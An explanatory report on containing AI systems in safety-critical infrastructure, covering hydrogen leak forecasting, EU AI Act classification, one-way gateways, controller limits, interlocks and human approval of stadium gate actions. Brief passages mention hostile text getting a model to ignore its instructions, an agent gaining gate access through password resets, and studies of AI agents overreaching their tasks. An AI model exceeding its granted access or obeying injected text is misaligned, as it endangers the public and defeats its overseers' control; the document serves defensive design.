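Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. When sensors detect that concentration, an independent emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. Shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, so operators would rather deal with a leak before it gets that far. But the sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours. The AI system produces a forecast in seconds:

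1. It treats a leak as having started when any of 29 sensors reads above 0.9% hydrogen.
2. Over the next ten seconds, seven small neural networks estimate how fast the hydrogen is escaping, and the system averages their answers.
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses that leak rate to forecast the concentration around the room, with a range of uncertainty.
4. If the forecast approaches 4%, the system recommends measures such as slower refuelling, more ventilation or water sprinklers. The operator decides whether to take them.

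The shutdown never uses the forecast. It has conventional logic of its own and acts as soon as its sensors reach the limit.

#### How accurate the forecast is

Flehmig and colleagues used data from 22 physical experiments and 10 simulations. The average error in the estimated leak rate was 0.052 grams per second, for leaks of about 0.03 to 1.27 grams per second. When the forecasting model received the true leak rate, its average error was 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen. In real use it would have only the estimated rate, which raised the error by 41% to 0.0249, or about 2.5 percentage points.

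They compare the smaller error with the sensors' accuracy of about one percentage point, which makes it look good, but it looks worse against the 4% flammability limit. If the forecast is 2.5 points too low, a prediction of 2% means the actual level is 4.5%, which is already flammable. The test readings averaged 10% hydrogen, so the typical error could be different near 4%, where an operator most needs an accurate forecast.

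The uncertainty range helps only a little. Ranges meant to contain 95% of the readings contained 99%, so they were reliable and somewhat conservative. But they averaged 12.8 percentage points wide, so many would cover both harmless and flammable air.

Large leaks are the most serious problem. The neural networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second because their training data included few examples of that size. The forecast would therefore understate the danger most when the danger was greatest. The system also keeps its ten-second estimate for the rest of the leak, so it could underestimate the leak if the hole grows.

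Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call the work a proof of concept. They ran the tests in a 5.8-metre channel with an open end, not in a ship, and still need to build the components that should detect bad sensor data and unfamiliar conditions.

#### Is it really level D?

The argument for level D is that the shutdown is independent of the AI system, which receives copies of the sensor readings and cannot stop the valves from closing. The technical report gives this some support by mentioning "what if" simulations that help a human supervisor as possible examples of level C or D.

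However, the forecast is meant to help operators prevent shutdowns. If it works, the shutdown will have to act less often, which is the technical report's example of level C. If it underestimates a leak, an operator who would have increased the ventilation may leave it alone, and the shutdown will have to act more often.

Operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand. An operator who sees signs of trouble in the other readings might do so early, but may wait if the forecast stays below the limit. The forecast can therefore influence one of the two ways of starting the safety function, so Level C is the better classification.

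The shutdown would stay enabled at either level, but the level would determine how developers could use the model. At level D, they could use it with existing safety methods and let it keep learning from new data. At level C, they would have to freeze the model before use and show that additional methods deal with its weaknesses, including those involving large leaks. A useful test would be to run operators through simulated leaks with and without the forecast, then compare how often the shutdown acts and how long operators wait before intervening.

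The system could qualify for level D if operators saw its output only after refuelling had finished, but that would remove most of its value. Similarly, an AI system at the stadium with no command path may still need safety work if staff act on its output.

### What researchers have let language models do in buildings

Advice about heating and ventilation is usually less dangerous than advice about hydrogen, so heating and ventilation are a natural place to try giving AI more freedom. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, the September 2026 review that found no language model issuing unsupervised safety commands, also assessed how close the research is to everyday use. It covers 66 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to March 2026 and sorts them into four levels of responsibility.

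| Responsibility level in the review | What happens | Nearest permission |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory, human decides | The model recommends, and an operator decides and acts | Advise |
| Model generates, human reviews | A person checks the model's code, report or settings before use | Advise |
| Autonomous, low risk | The model sends commands in a bounded setting, such as a comfort setpoint | Act within fixed limits |
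| Autonomous, high risk | The model sends commands that affect safety, such as emergency ventilation, without approval | A command path to a safety-critical control |

The model has more influence under human review than the second row suggests, because control code may run for years without anyone looking at it again once an engineer has approved it. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, code for an automatic safety function would be level B1, so a quick reading would not be enough.

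The review classed no studies as ready for use, three as near-term and 63 as research only. Only four studies were pilots in real buildings, and none of them reported sustained operation. Two of the four described the same office trial, so there were three separate deployments.

The office trial is the best evidence for letting a language model influence temperature settings. The researchers reported energy savings of 47.9% over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. That is a large saving, but the trial involved one office and did not cover a full year of weather. Both papers about the trial count as near-term. The third near-term study used a language model to extract information from documents about 13 buildings, which improved coverage by about 30%.

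Of 15 studies whose main subject was control, 12 used only simulated buildings. One of the 12, on a hospital's cooling plant, reported energy savings of 1.9% over an expert's policy. The paper describes the work as a field study, but the reviewers found that the evaluation ran in a simulator calibrated to the plant.

The review probably underestimates what current models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the most common models in the studies, and far stronger ones were available by late 2026. Peer-reviewed papers also lag behind engineering practice. Another limitation is that a single reviewer classified the studies. But most studies failed the readiness test because they lacked trials in real buildings, and using a better model wouldn't change that. The stadium's trial period, with the AI system advising on lounge temperatures, would provide such a trial.

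The review's minimum safeguards are similar to the five conditions for operational controls. They include fixed limits outside the language model, a fallback controller, tests on real building data, and a log that records the model's instructions, sources and outputs and each time staff overrode it. The stadium should keep such a log from the first day of the trial, since frequent overrides would be a reason not to let the system act.

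The reviewers see more immediate value in routine work, such as fixing inconsistent sensor names and finding the right page in a manual. Conventional controllers are still better for fast numerical control. An owner might therefore gain more from an AI system that can only read the building's records than from one that moves the dampers.

### When EU law treats AI as a safety component

Besides making these engineering decisions about permissions, a site in the European Union has to check the AI Act. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as training data, technical documentation and quality management. Whether AI in physical equipment is high-risk often depends on whether it is a safety component.

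A component qualifies as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the concept. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as its provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

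Despite this narrowing, an AI system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls when lift doors close. The provider may intend only to move people efficiently, but a malfunction could injure someone. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rules by marketing the stadium's lift controller as an "optimiser".

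The new wording does not settle how to treat independent protections. The three-tier procedure takes the lounge heater's thermal cut-out into account, but the legal definition does not mention such protections. Owners should get legal advice before assuming that an operational control is outside the definition.

#### Which safety components are high-risk, and from when

Under the EU AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if it falls into one of two categories. The first is components of products, such as lifts, that are covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and need an independent conformity assessment. The second is components with a use listed in Annex III, which for infrastructure means critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

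| Route | Possible example near the stadium | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III: listed uses | AI that adjusts the traffic lights outside | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I: regulated products | AI that controls lift doors | 2 August 2028 |

Because stadiums are not on the Annex III infrastructure list, an AI system that released a stadium's exit gates could have an obvious safety function without being high-risk under that list. The system could still cause a crush, so the owners should not give it more freedom to act because the list omits stadiums.

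The Annex III duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market before the new date will come under them only if they are substantially modified after it. A supplier that updates its model every few months may therefore lose this exemption sooner than it expects. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

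The amendment also moves machinery to a part of Annex I where fewer of the Act's duties apply. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI in machinery will need to comply only with that sector's safety rules, which must provide equivalent protection. This could affect powered gates, if they count as machinery.

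Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

#### The Commission's examples

The Commission has published examples to help companies apply the definition. Those for European Commission guidance on critical infrastructure include the following.

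| AI system | Safety component? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow | No | It does not directly change anything, and traffic can run without it |
| Detects grid anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions |
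| Detects grid anomalies for a human operator to check | No | It only adds to the information behind a decision |
| Warns a grid control centre about likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |

If a control-room operator always copies the traffic-flow analysis into the signal timings, the two traffic examples differ little in practice. Under the three-tier procedure, the tier would depend on what the operator actually does.

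The two grid examples are hard to tell apart. In both, software looks for unusual patterns while the grid is running, and a person decides what to do. The system in scope supports decisions about critical functions, while the one out of scope "enriches" decisions. A system that flags an anomaly for an operator, who checks it and then shuts down a line, seems to fit both descriptions. A company should probably assume such a system is in scope if operators use it to make decisions about shutdown or stability.

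The Commission's other examples differ on whether to include systems that only provide information. It includes a live translation tool for transport staff, although the tool only conveys words, because misunderstandings between drivers and the control centre could endanger people. Yet it excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can detect danger but cannot intervene. In explaining the European Commission rules for products, however, it counts monitoring and detecting dangerous situations as a safety function.

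That broader reading could cover the hydrogen forecast, because the forecast is meant to help people prevent a dangerous build-up of gas. It might therefore be a safety component even if the claim to level D were correct. Whether it was also high-risk would depend on the product and the assessment that product needs. Neither a technical grade from ISO/IEC TR 5469 nor a tier can therefore replace the legal check.

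#### The guidelines are still a draft

The examples come from guidelines that the European Commission published for comment in May 2026, before the narrower definition became law. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) both carry a notice that a final version will follow. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission has promised to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software. In September, the Commission's page of infrastructure examples still labelled the guidelines a draft.

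Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators are likely to start from them. An owner who relies on an example now should record which version it came from, why the site's system matches it, and what operators do with the output, then review that record when the final text appears.

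## Separating the AI system from the actuators

Once the owners have decided what the AI system may do with each control, they need a barrier that enforces the decision. The barrier has to work the same way whatever the AI system outputs, so it belongs in the network, the controller or the wiring. Writing "never open the exit gates" in the AI system's instructions is the easiest option and is worth doing, but it isn't a barrier. If it is the only safeguard, a system with a login to the gates can still open them when the language model misapplies the instruction or hostile text gets the model to ignore it.

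| Measure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data transfer | Commands from the AI system entering the control network | Staff act on bad advice |
| An account that cannot write | Commands over a two-way link | The AI system gets hold of another login |
| Limits in the controller | Extreme, sudden or prolonged changes | Poor settings within the limits |
| Independent interlock | Dangerous commands from the ordinary controller | A fault that affects both systems |
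| Defined safe state | Danger when the AI system or its link fails | The AI system keeps running but is wrong |

### Sending data out one way

An AI system that only reads or advises needs a copy of the site's data but no access to the control network. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of that network without giving the AI system a standing connection into it. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2026 with agencies from six other countries, describes one way to do this. The control network's data store sends its records to a second store in a buffer network, and outside systems query only the copy. At the stadium, the copy could include gate positions, crowd counts and room temperatures.

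A firewall that lets a computer inside the network open an outbound connection usually lets the replies back in, so the link is not one-way, and somebody can change the firewall's settings by mistake. A data diode physically removes the return path, for example by having a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. NIST's glossary describes a *unidirectional gateway* as a combination of hardware that cannot send anything back and software that copies databases across.

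The receiving side can't request a lost message again, so the sender should number and time-stamp every message. Otherwise the AI system might keep forecasting from a crowd count that stopped updating ten minutes ago.

NCSC points out that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data, and advises against fitting a diode in each direction with software to manage the exchange. If the owners later wanted the AI system to set the lounge temperature, adding a second diode would open a route into the network that carries gate commands. It would be safer to move the lounge's ventilation controller to a separate network and connect the AI system only to that network.

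### An account that cannot write

Some links have to be two-way, for instance because an old controller supplies a reading only when another computer requests it. The AI system then needs its own read-only account. CISA and its partners want logs to distinguish the AI system from staff and other machines, which would help an investigator trace a command to its source.

The controller, or a device in front of it, has to enforce the permission. Removing the "open gate" button from the AI system's screen achieves little if the controller still accepts the same command over the network. Many older controllers have no accounts and execute any correctly formatted command. NCSC's guidance describes firewalls that inspect each message and can distinguish read requests from write commands. These firewalls have to decrypt encrypted messages first, which makes them attractive targets.

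A read-only account also gives little protection if the AI system can obtain an account that can send commands. An engineer may have saved the password for one on the computer where the AI system runs. An AI agent that resets staff passwords for the office help desk could provide access to the gates by resetting an operator's password, though few people would think of the agent as connected to them.

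### Limits checked in the controller

If the AI system eventually sets the lounge temperature by itself, it will need permission to write to the ventilation controller. That controller should check each request against limits on value, rate and duration. ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls this kind of arrangement a safety cage. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes a conventional function that works out the acceptable range of outputs for the current input and keeps the AI's output within it.

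The example limits for the lounge were 19 to 24°C, with no more than 1°C of change in half an hour. Suppose each setpoint from the AI system also expires after an hour, and the controller then returns to its own schedule of 21°C. The setpoint is 22°C at the start of the evening.

| Time | Request from the AI system | Response of the controller | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 16°C | Refuses, because the value is below 19°C | 22°C |
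| 18:05 | 20°C | Moves by the permitted 1°C | 21°C |
| 18:35 | 20°C | Accepts | 20°C |
| 19:35 | None | Cancels the expired setpoint | 21°C |

It is better for the controller to refuse the 16°C request than to treat it as 19°C, because a request so far out of range suggests that the AI system has misread something. The request for 20°C was reasonable apart from the speed of the change.

Limits can also be too tight. According to the technical report, simple limits may leave the AI doing little more than imitating the limiter. If the owners allowed only 20.5 to 21.5°C, the AI might offer little advantage over the old thermostat.

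A request can satisfy every limit and still be impractical. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* gives the example of a temperature the plant can't reach because its cooling is already at full power. On a hot night, a setpoint of 19°C might run the stadium's chillers at full capacity while the lounge stays at 23°C. The tutorial proposes testing such requests in a simulation first, and passing control to a conventional fallback if the AI system keeps proposing unworkable ones. A simulation takes longer than a range check, but the delay is acceptable when setting the temperature of a lounge.

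#### When the equipment responds slowly

A fixed limit can fail even when the AI system stays within it. Suppose the AI system also controls the lounge's fresh-air fan, and the safety cage lets it run the fan at minimum speed while carbon dioxide is below 1,500 parts per million (ppm). The figures are illustrative. The room holds 1,000 cubic metres of air and 300 guests, who together breathe out about 0.09 cubic metres of carbon dioxide a minute. With almost no fresh air, the level rises by 90 ppm a minute.

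At 1,500 ppm, the cage switches the fan to full speed, but the dampers take time to open and the fresh air takes time to spread. If the total delay is five minutes and the level keeps rising by 90 ppm per minute, it reaches 1,500 + 5 × 90 = 1,950 ppm without the AI system breaking any rule.

The limit has to allow for what happens during the delay. The fan may stay at minimum speed only while

C + r × d < 1,500

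where C is the current level, r is how fast it could rise and d is the delay. With 300 guests, the fan must speed up at 1,050 ppm. With 30 guests, the level rises by only 9 ppm a minute, so the fan can wait until 1,455. A fixed threshold of 1,050 would work in both cases but would waste energy in a nearly empty room.

For equipment like this, the technical report suggests barrier functions, a method from control theory. They define a region of safe conditions that the equipment will not leave, even under the worst command the limits allow. A train's braking curve works in much the same way. Because these regions are typically conservative, the report suggests using the boundary to decide when a conventional controller should take over.

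If r comes from the AI system's own count of the guests, an error in the count also loosens the cage, so the cage should use the largest number of people who could be in the room, or a separate sensor. A stuffy lounge is unlikely to injure anyone, but a boiler could. Its pressure may also keep rising after the burner stops, so its trip has to act early enough to allow for that.

### An independent interlock

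Limits in the ordinary controller give no protection if that controller fails. HSE distinguishes trips, like the one on the boiler, from interlocks, which block an action that could start an accident, such as moving a lift with its doors open. HSE advises against self-resetting trips unless there is a good reason for them.

The simplest interlocks need no software. At the exit gates, the current that holds the latches shut can pass through a relay contact in the fire panel. When the panel opens the contact, the latches lose power and release, and a "lock" command from the gate controller has no effect.

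Larger sites often use a programmable safety controller as well. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry association, describes four ways to arrange it beside the everyday controller:

- Air-gapped: the two have separate controllers, networks and engineering workstations.
- Interfaced: a simple data link connects two otherwise separate systems.
- Integrated: separate controllers share a network, and sometimes an engineering workstation.
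- Common: one controller does both jobs.

According to The 61508 Association, integrated systems were becoming more widespread in 2017, while "common" systems were still rare. Manufacturers can get any of the four types certified, but equipment certification doesn't stop one engineer from making the same mistake in both halves of a system.

For the exit gates, an air-gapped or interfaced design is better once an AI system can write to anything on the everyday network. With a shared workstation, a compromise of the everyday system could spread to the safety program. Everyday controllers also change much more often than safety systems, and fewer of those changes require new safety tests when the equipment is separate. Safety controllers still need security even when they are separated from the AI system. In 2017, attackers tampered with the safety controllers at an industrial plant.

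### When the AI system or its link fails

The lounge's ordinary controller can take over from the AI system only if it detects the failure. It can do this by checking for a regular signal from the AI system. The signal should come from the part of the program that makes the decisions, because a signal from another part could continue after the decision-making part had frozen.

Holding the last room temperature setting is acceptable for an hour or so, but not indefinitely. Advice also needs a safe state, because people may assume that nothing is wrong when the advice stops.

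| What the AI system provides | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|
| Food-stall queue times | Screens go blank after five minutes without new data |
| Lounge setpoint | Controller returns to its own schedule |
| Crowding warnings to staff | Display shows that warnings are unavailable, and the duty manager sends more stewards |
| Crowding warnings to the signaller | Signaller slows approaching trains as if a crowd were waiting |

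The exit gates are not in the table because nothing about them should change. Releasing them only requires removing power, so it is what HSE calls a passive action. Smoke extraction is active because its fans need electricity throughout the fire. Cutting their power therefore cannot be the safe state, and their supply needs to be as dependable as the rest of the function.

Wrong output from an AI system is harder to detect than missing output. The technical report suggests monitoring for inputs unlike the training data and for outputs outside known boundaries, but warns that a model can be wrong with high confidence. The thermal cut-out therefore remains necessary even if the AI system has a good monitor.

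### CERN's two access systems

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, separates everyday access from personnel safety at its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. The main danger is radiation from the particle beam. Hakulinen, Ninin and Hunt (2025), in *Safety norms in Personnel Protection Systems at CERN*, give the rule that people and the beam must never be present at the same time.

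*The LHC Access System*, by Ladzinski, Valentini and colleagues, describes how CERN separates access control from safety at the Large Hadron Collider. The access control system checks people's identity, permission and training, then operates the doors. It handled more than 166,000 requests to pass in three months of 2009. A separate access safety system monitors the doors and the equipment that can stop the beam. It prevents the beam from starting while people are inside and stops it if anyone breaks in. It can also override access control at any time. Keeping the systems separate let CERN choose different hardware and software for each and concentrate its testing on the safety functions.

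The safety system runs on a private network with safety-rated controllers. A hard-wired loop of relays can also stop the beam if somebody breaches the outer perimeter. *Access Safety Systems* (Ladzinski, Delamare and colleagues) explains that using a second technology reduces the risk of a shared fault. The relays also respond faster than the controllers, which wait for several timeouts before moving to a safe state and might be too slow.

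Separation has caused some problems. People enter through booths with an inner and an outer door. If the safety system acted while somebody was partway through, it could briefly register both doors as open and cancel its record that staff had searched the area. Staff then had to search it again. The team therefore designed booths for another accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, in which one controller runs both tasks and gives safety priority. Experienced engineers may reasonably accept less separation to avoid false alarms. But both tasks were conventional control, so the design is no precedent for running an AI model on the stadium's fire panel.

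The two systems have also aged differently. CERN replaced the access control software and hardware in an upgrade that began in 2018. *Squeezing every last drop* (Hakulinen, Chapuis and colleagues, 2025) says that CERN will extend the life of the safety system, which will have served for more than 20 years by 2030. The stadium could similarly replace its AI system every year and keep the same gate release for decades. The separation at CERN is not complete, though. *Redesign and Upgrade of the LHC Access Control System* (Hakulinen, Di Luca and colleagues) points out that most access doors involve both systems and that changes to one often affect the other.

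### From AI advice to an open gate

With these measures in place, the AI system can influence the exit gates only through a person:

1. Cameras and gate sensors send data to the control network, and a one-way gateway copies it to the AI system.
2. The AI system forecasts that the concourse will be full in six minutes. A warning appears on a screen outside the control network.
3. An operator reads the warning, checks the cameras and decides whether to open the gates from a separate console.
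4. The gate controller receives the operator's command and cuts the power to the latches.
5. In a fire, the fire panel cuts the same power through its own relay, whatever the gate controller commands.
6. A switch on each gate warns the railway's signaller that it has opened, through wiring the AI system doesn't use.

The operator can follow bad advice at step 3, so a separated AI system may still count as level C under ISO/IEC TR 5469.

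#### Hidden links

Two systems can look separate on a drawing and still fail together. HSE's list of things they may share includes components, power, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff. At the exit gates, an inspector might find these links:

- **Sensors.** The AI system and the operator both rely on the same camera. If its picture freezes, the operator's check will seem to confirm a wrong forecast. A steward at the gate would be an independent check.
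- **Networks.** A contractor has fitted a mobile modem to the gate controller for remote support, bypassing the one-way gateway.
- **Power.** Somebody has added a backup battery between the fire panel's relay and the latches. When the relay opens, the battery keeps the gates locked.
- **Maintenance tools.** One laptop programs both the gate controller and the fire panel. If the technician uses an AI coding assistant on it, an AI system has a route to both.

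Even a small shared cause of failure can greatly reduce the benefit of a second protection. Suppose the fire panel and the manual switch beside each gate each fail to release the latches 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as the misplaced battery, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009², or about 0.0011 (roughly 1 in 900). A third release switch on the same wiring would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

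### Testing the separation

CERN engineers test access systems in stages, starting with the wiring, then individual devices, whole sites and finally the complete machine. They simulate missing parts in the earlier stages, but safety officers remove all simulations and other shortcuts for the final test, according to Hakulinen, Di Luca and colleagues. The stadium should do the same, since a temporary bypass could easily stay in place after the engineers leave.

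The test needs an empty site, a warning to the railway and a person with a key at every gate. Somebody who did not install the system should run the test. Testers should send the forbidden commands directly from the AI system's account, using ordinary network tools. Asking the AI system to open the gates would prove little, because if it declined, nobody would know whether the barrier would have blocked the command.

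| Disconnect or command | What must happen | What shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Send test messages inward through the one-way gateway | Nothing reaches the control network | Any message arrives |
| Send "lock" and "unlock" to a gate from the AI system's account | The gate doesn't move, and the log records where each attempt came from | Any movement, or a missing or misleading log entry |
| Request 16°C for the lounge, then a 2°C change, then send nothing | The controller refuses the first, limits the second and later returns to its schedule | The lounge controller accepts a forbidden value or keeps an expired one |
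| Switch off the AI system, then restore it and unplug its link | The gates and fire panel work as before; staff and the signaller see that warnings are unavailable | Another function stops, or an old warning still looks current |
| Command the gate controller to keep the gates locked, then set off the fire alarm | Every gate releases within the time the owners have set, and the signaller gets a warning | One gate stays shut or locks again, or no warning arrives |
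| Repeat the fire test with the gate controller off, then with mains power off | Every gate still releases | A battery or another controller keeps a gate locked |
| Try to change the fire panel's program from the gate controller's maintenance laptop | The panel rejects the change | The laptop can alter both systems |

The fire test with a contrary "lock" command is the most informative because it shows whether the fire panel or the gate controller prevails when they conflict. A test that only sets off the alarm could pass even if the gate controller could override the fire panel.

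The owners should reject the installation if any row in the table fails. They should repeat the full test after any change to the accounts, gateway, controllers or wiring, and at least once a year, as CERN does with its proof tests. A new AI model should not require another gate test if none of those has changed, although staff may still need to check the model's advice.

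## Human approval of safety-critical actions

These barriers leave the operator as the last check on the AI system's advice about the exit gates. But an operator can approve that advice without checking it, and the approval then records only that somebody pressed a button. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) likewise notes that in engineering work, a recorded human acceptance does not show that the accepted item is correct.

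### Approving, deciding and supervising

Suppose the AI system forecasts that the concourse will be full in six minutes. The owners could involve the operator in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a proposal | Reads "open gates 3 and 4" and presses "approve" or "refuse" | Gates stay shut | Approval becomes a habit |
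| Deciding independently | Checks the cameras, asks a steward and decides before seeing any recommendation | Gates stay shut | It takes longer and needs a skilled operator |
| Supervising with a power to stop | Watches while the AI system operates the gates | Gates open | The operator may react too late |

An operator who approves or supervises the AI system's commands still gives it a command path, because a command goes through once the operator approves it or fails to stop it. Only decisions the operator makes independently fit the default for safety-critical controls. The AI system can still prompt the operator to look at stair 4, as long as it doesn't recommend an action.

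In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision provides only "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that human approval can work, but want designers to show why it would work in their particular system. According to *From model failure to system harm*, which concerns healthcare, a clinician needs to be present and to have the knowledge to judge the AI's advice, the mental capacity to think about it, the authority to reject it and a real opportunity to intervene.

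Infrastructure owners can use a drill to test whether operators check the AI system's recommendations before approving them. They show several operators the same crowd footage, but tell half of them that the AI system recommends opening the gates and the other half that it recommends keeping them shut. If the footage makes the right answer clear and the operators still follow whichever recommendation they were given, they are approving the AI system's decisions without checking them.

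Supervision suits tasks that a person can interrupt before any harm occurs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. That may be sensible for software work, but it would be a poor way to supervise a gate, because people may already have gone through by the time someone stops the motor. The 737 MAX pilots could also intervene, but they could not work out what was wrong in time.

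### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem the system did not flag.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, partly because the AI product was simulated.

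Intensive-care doctors did much better in another simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each chose drug doses for six simulated patients, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for senior help. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

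The conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the system prospectively. They had also made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that asking people to do this reduces over-reliance. Eye-tracking data, available for half of the doctors, suggest that they looked back at the patient's chart or monitor no more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They were probably comparing the advice with the judgement they had already formed.

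Reviewers also catch some types of error more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables in company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for choosing a figure. A control-room operator might similarly notice a proposal to open a gate that doesn't exist, but miss that a forecast doesn't account for a cancelled train.

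Workers who had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. If the stadium's "refuse" button opens a form where operators must give reasons, they will probably refuse less often too. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no consistent difference, so paying operators to be careful may not help much.

People also approve actions that an AI agent should not take. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve each action accepted 96 of the 238 that went beyond the agent's task, or 40%. In an initial sample of 94 people, participants who wrote permission rules in advance still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action.

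*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reported the lowest rates of over-reliance, with 9.0% of a general-public sample and 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy at West Point following incorrect AI advice. The study did not measure how often people missed something because the AI had not mentioned it.

The results vary too much for the stadium's owners to use a catch rate from any of these studies, especially as most of the participants were doctors or members of the public. The owners would have to test their own operators in a simulator, using wrong proposals that look plausible.

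### Fifty proposals a day, or five a year

If an AI system makes 50 proposals a day and 1% of them are wrong, the operator will see about 183 wrong proposals a year (50 × 365 × 0.01). An operator who catches 90% of them will approve about 18, and one who catches only half will approve about 91.

An operator can also refuse a correct proposal. The table uses an assumed rate of 5% for these refusals and compares the busy system with one that makes five proposals a year.

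| | 50 proposals a day | 5 proposals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals per year | 182.5 | 0.05 |
| Wrong approvals, if the operator catches 90% | 18 | 0.005 (one in 200 years) |
| Wrong approvals, if the operator catches 50% | 91 | 0.025 (one in 40 years) |
| Correct proposals refused | 903 | 0.25 (one in 4 years) |

An operator who reviews 50 proposals a day, of which 1 in 100 is wrong, has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve each decision start rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. Limits in the controller are therefore a better safeguard than an approval button for frequent, low-risk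 changes, such as adjusting lounge temperatures.

At five proposals a year, fatigue is unlikely, but the operators get almost no practice. If ten people share the shifts, each sees a real proposal about once every two years. Wrong refusals also matter more. Suppose all five proposals are to open the exit gates because of a fire, and a needless release is again a third as harmful as leaving the gates shut in a real fire. An operator who catches 90% of errors prevents 0.045 needless releases a year, which would do as much harm as 0.015 failures to open in a fire. But the same operator causes about 0.25 such failures a year by refusing correct proposals, so the approval step does far more harm than good. If operators got 1 response in 10 wrong, as HSE assumes for alarms, they would refuse about twice as many correct proposals.

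If the AI system is much less accurate in emergencies, and 20% of its proposals are wrong, approval becomes slightly better than no approval. The operator then prevents 0.9 needless releases a year, equivalent to 0.3 failures to open, and causes only 0.2 failures to open. At five uses a year, the owners would need decades to find out which error rate is closer to the truth.

In a fire, the fire panel can release the gates by its fixed rule, without human approval. Human decisions are more useful when there is no fire alarm but opening the gates might relieve crowding.

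### What each safeguard costs in delay

Safeguards on a human decision take time. If five people reach the shut gates each second, a ten-second delay adds 50 people to the crowd. The times in the table below are illustrative, and owners should measure their own in drills. The gate release in the table is for relieving crowding, not for letting people escape a fire.

| Design choice | Delay for a siren | Delay for a gate release |
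|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a source other than the AI system | 30 seconds to reach a steward near the reported danger | 15 seconds to ask the steward at the gate |
| Separate physical panel | 10 seconds to cross the room | 10 seconds |
| Two-person confirmation | 20 seconds if both people are in the room | 20 seconds |
| Time limit with a stated default | At most 60 seconds in total, then the siren sounds | At most 60 seconds in total, then the gates stay shut |
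| Quick way to cancel or correct | None beforehand | None beforehand |

The checks before a gate release take 45 seconds in total, during which another 225 people arrive. The delay may be acceptable if the AI system gave six minutes' warning, but not if the crowd is already pressing against the gates. A steward who sees the crowd pressing should be able to use the switch beside the gate without asking anyone.

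#### Evidence and approval screens

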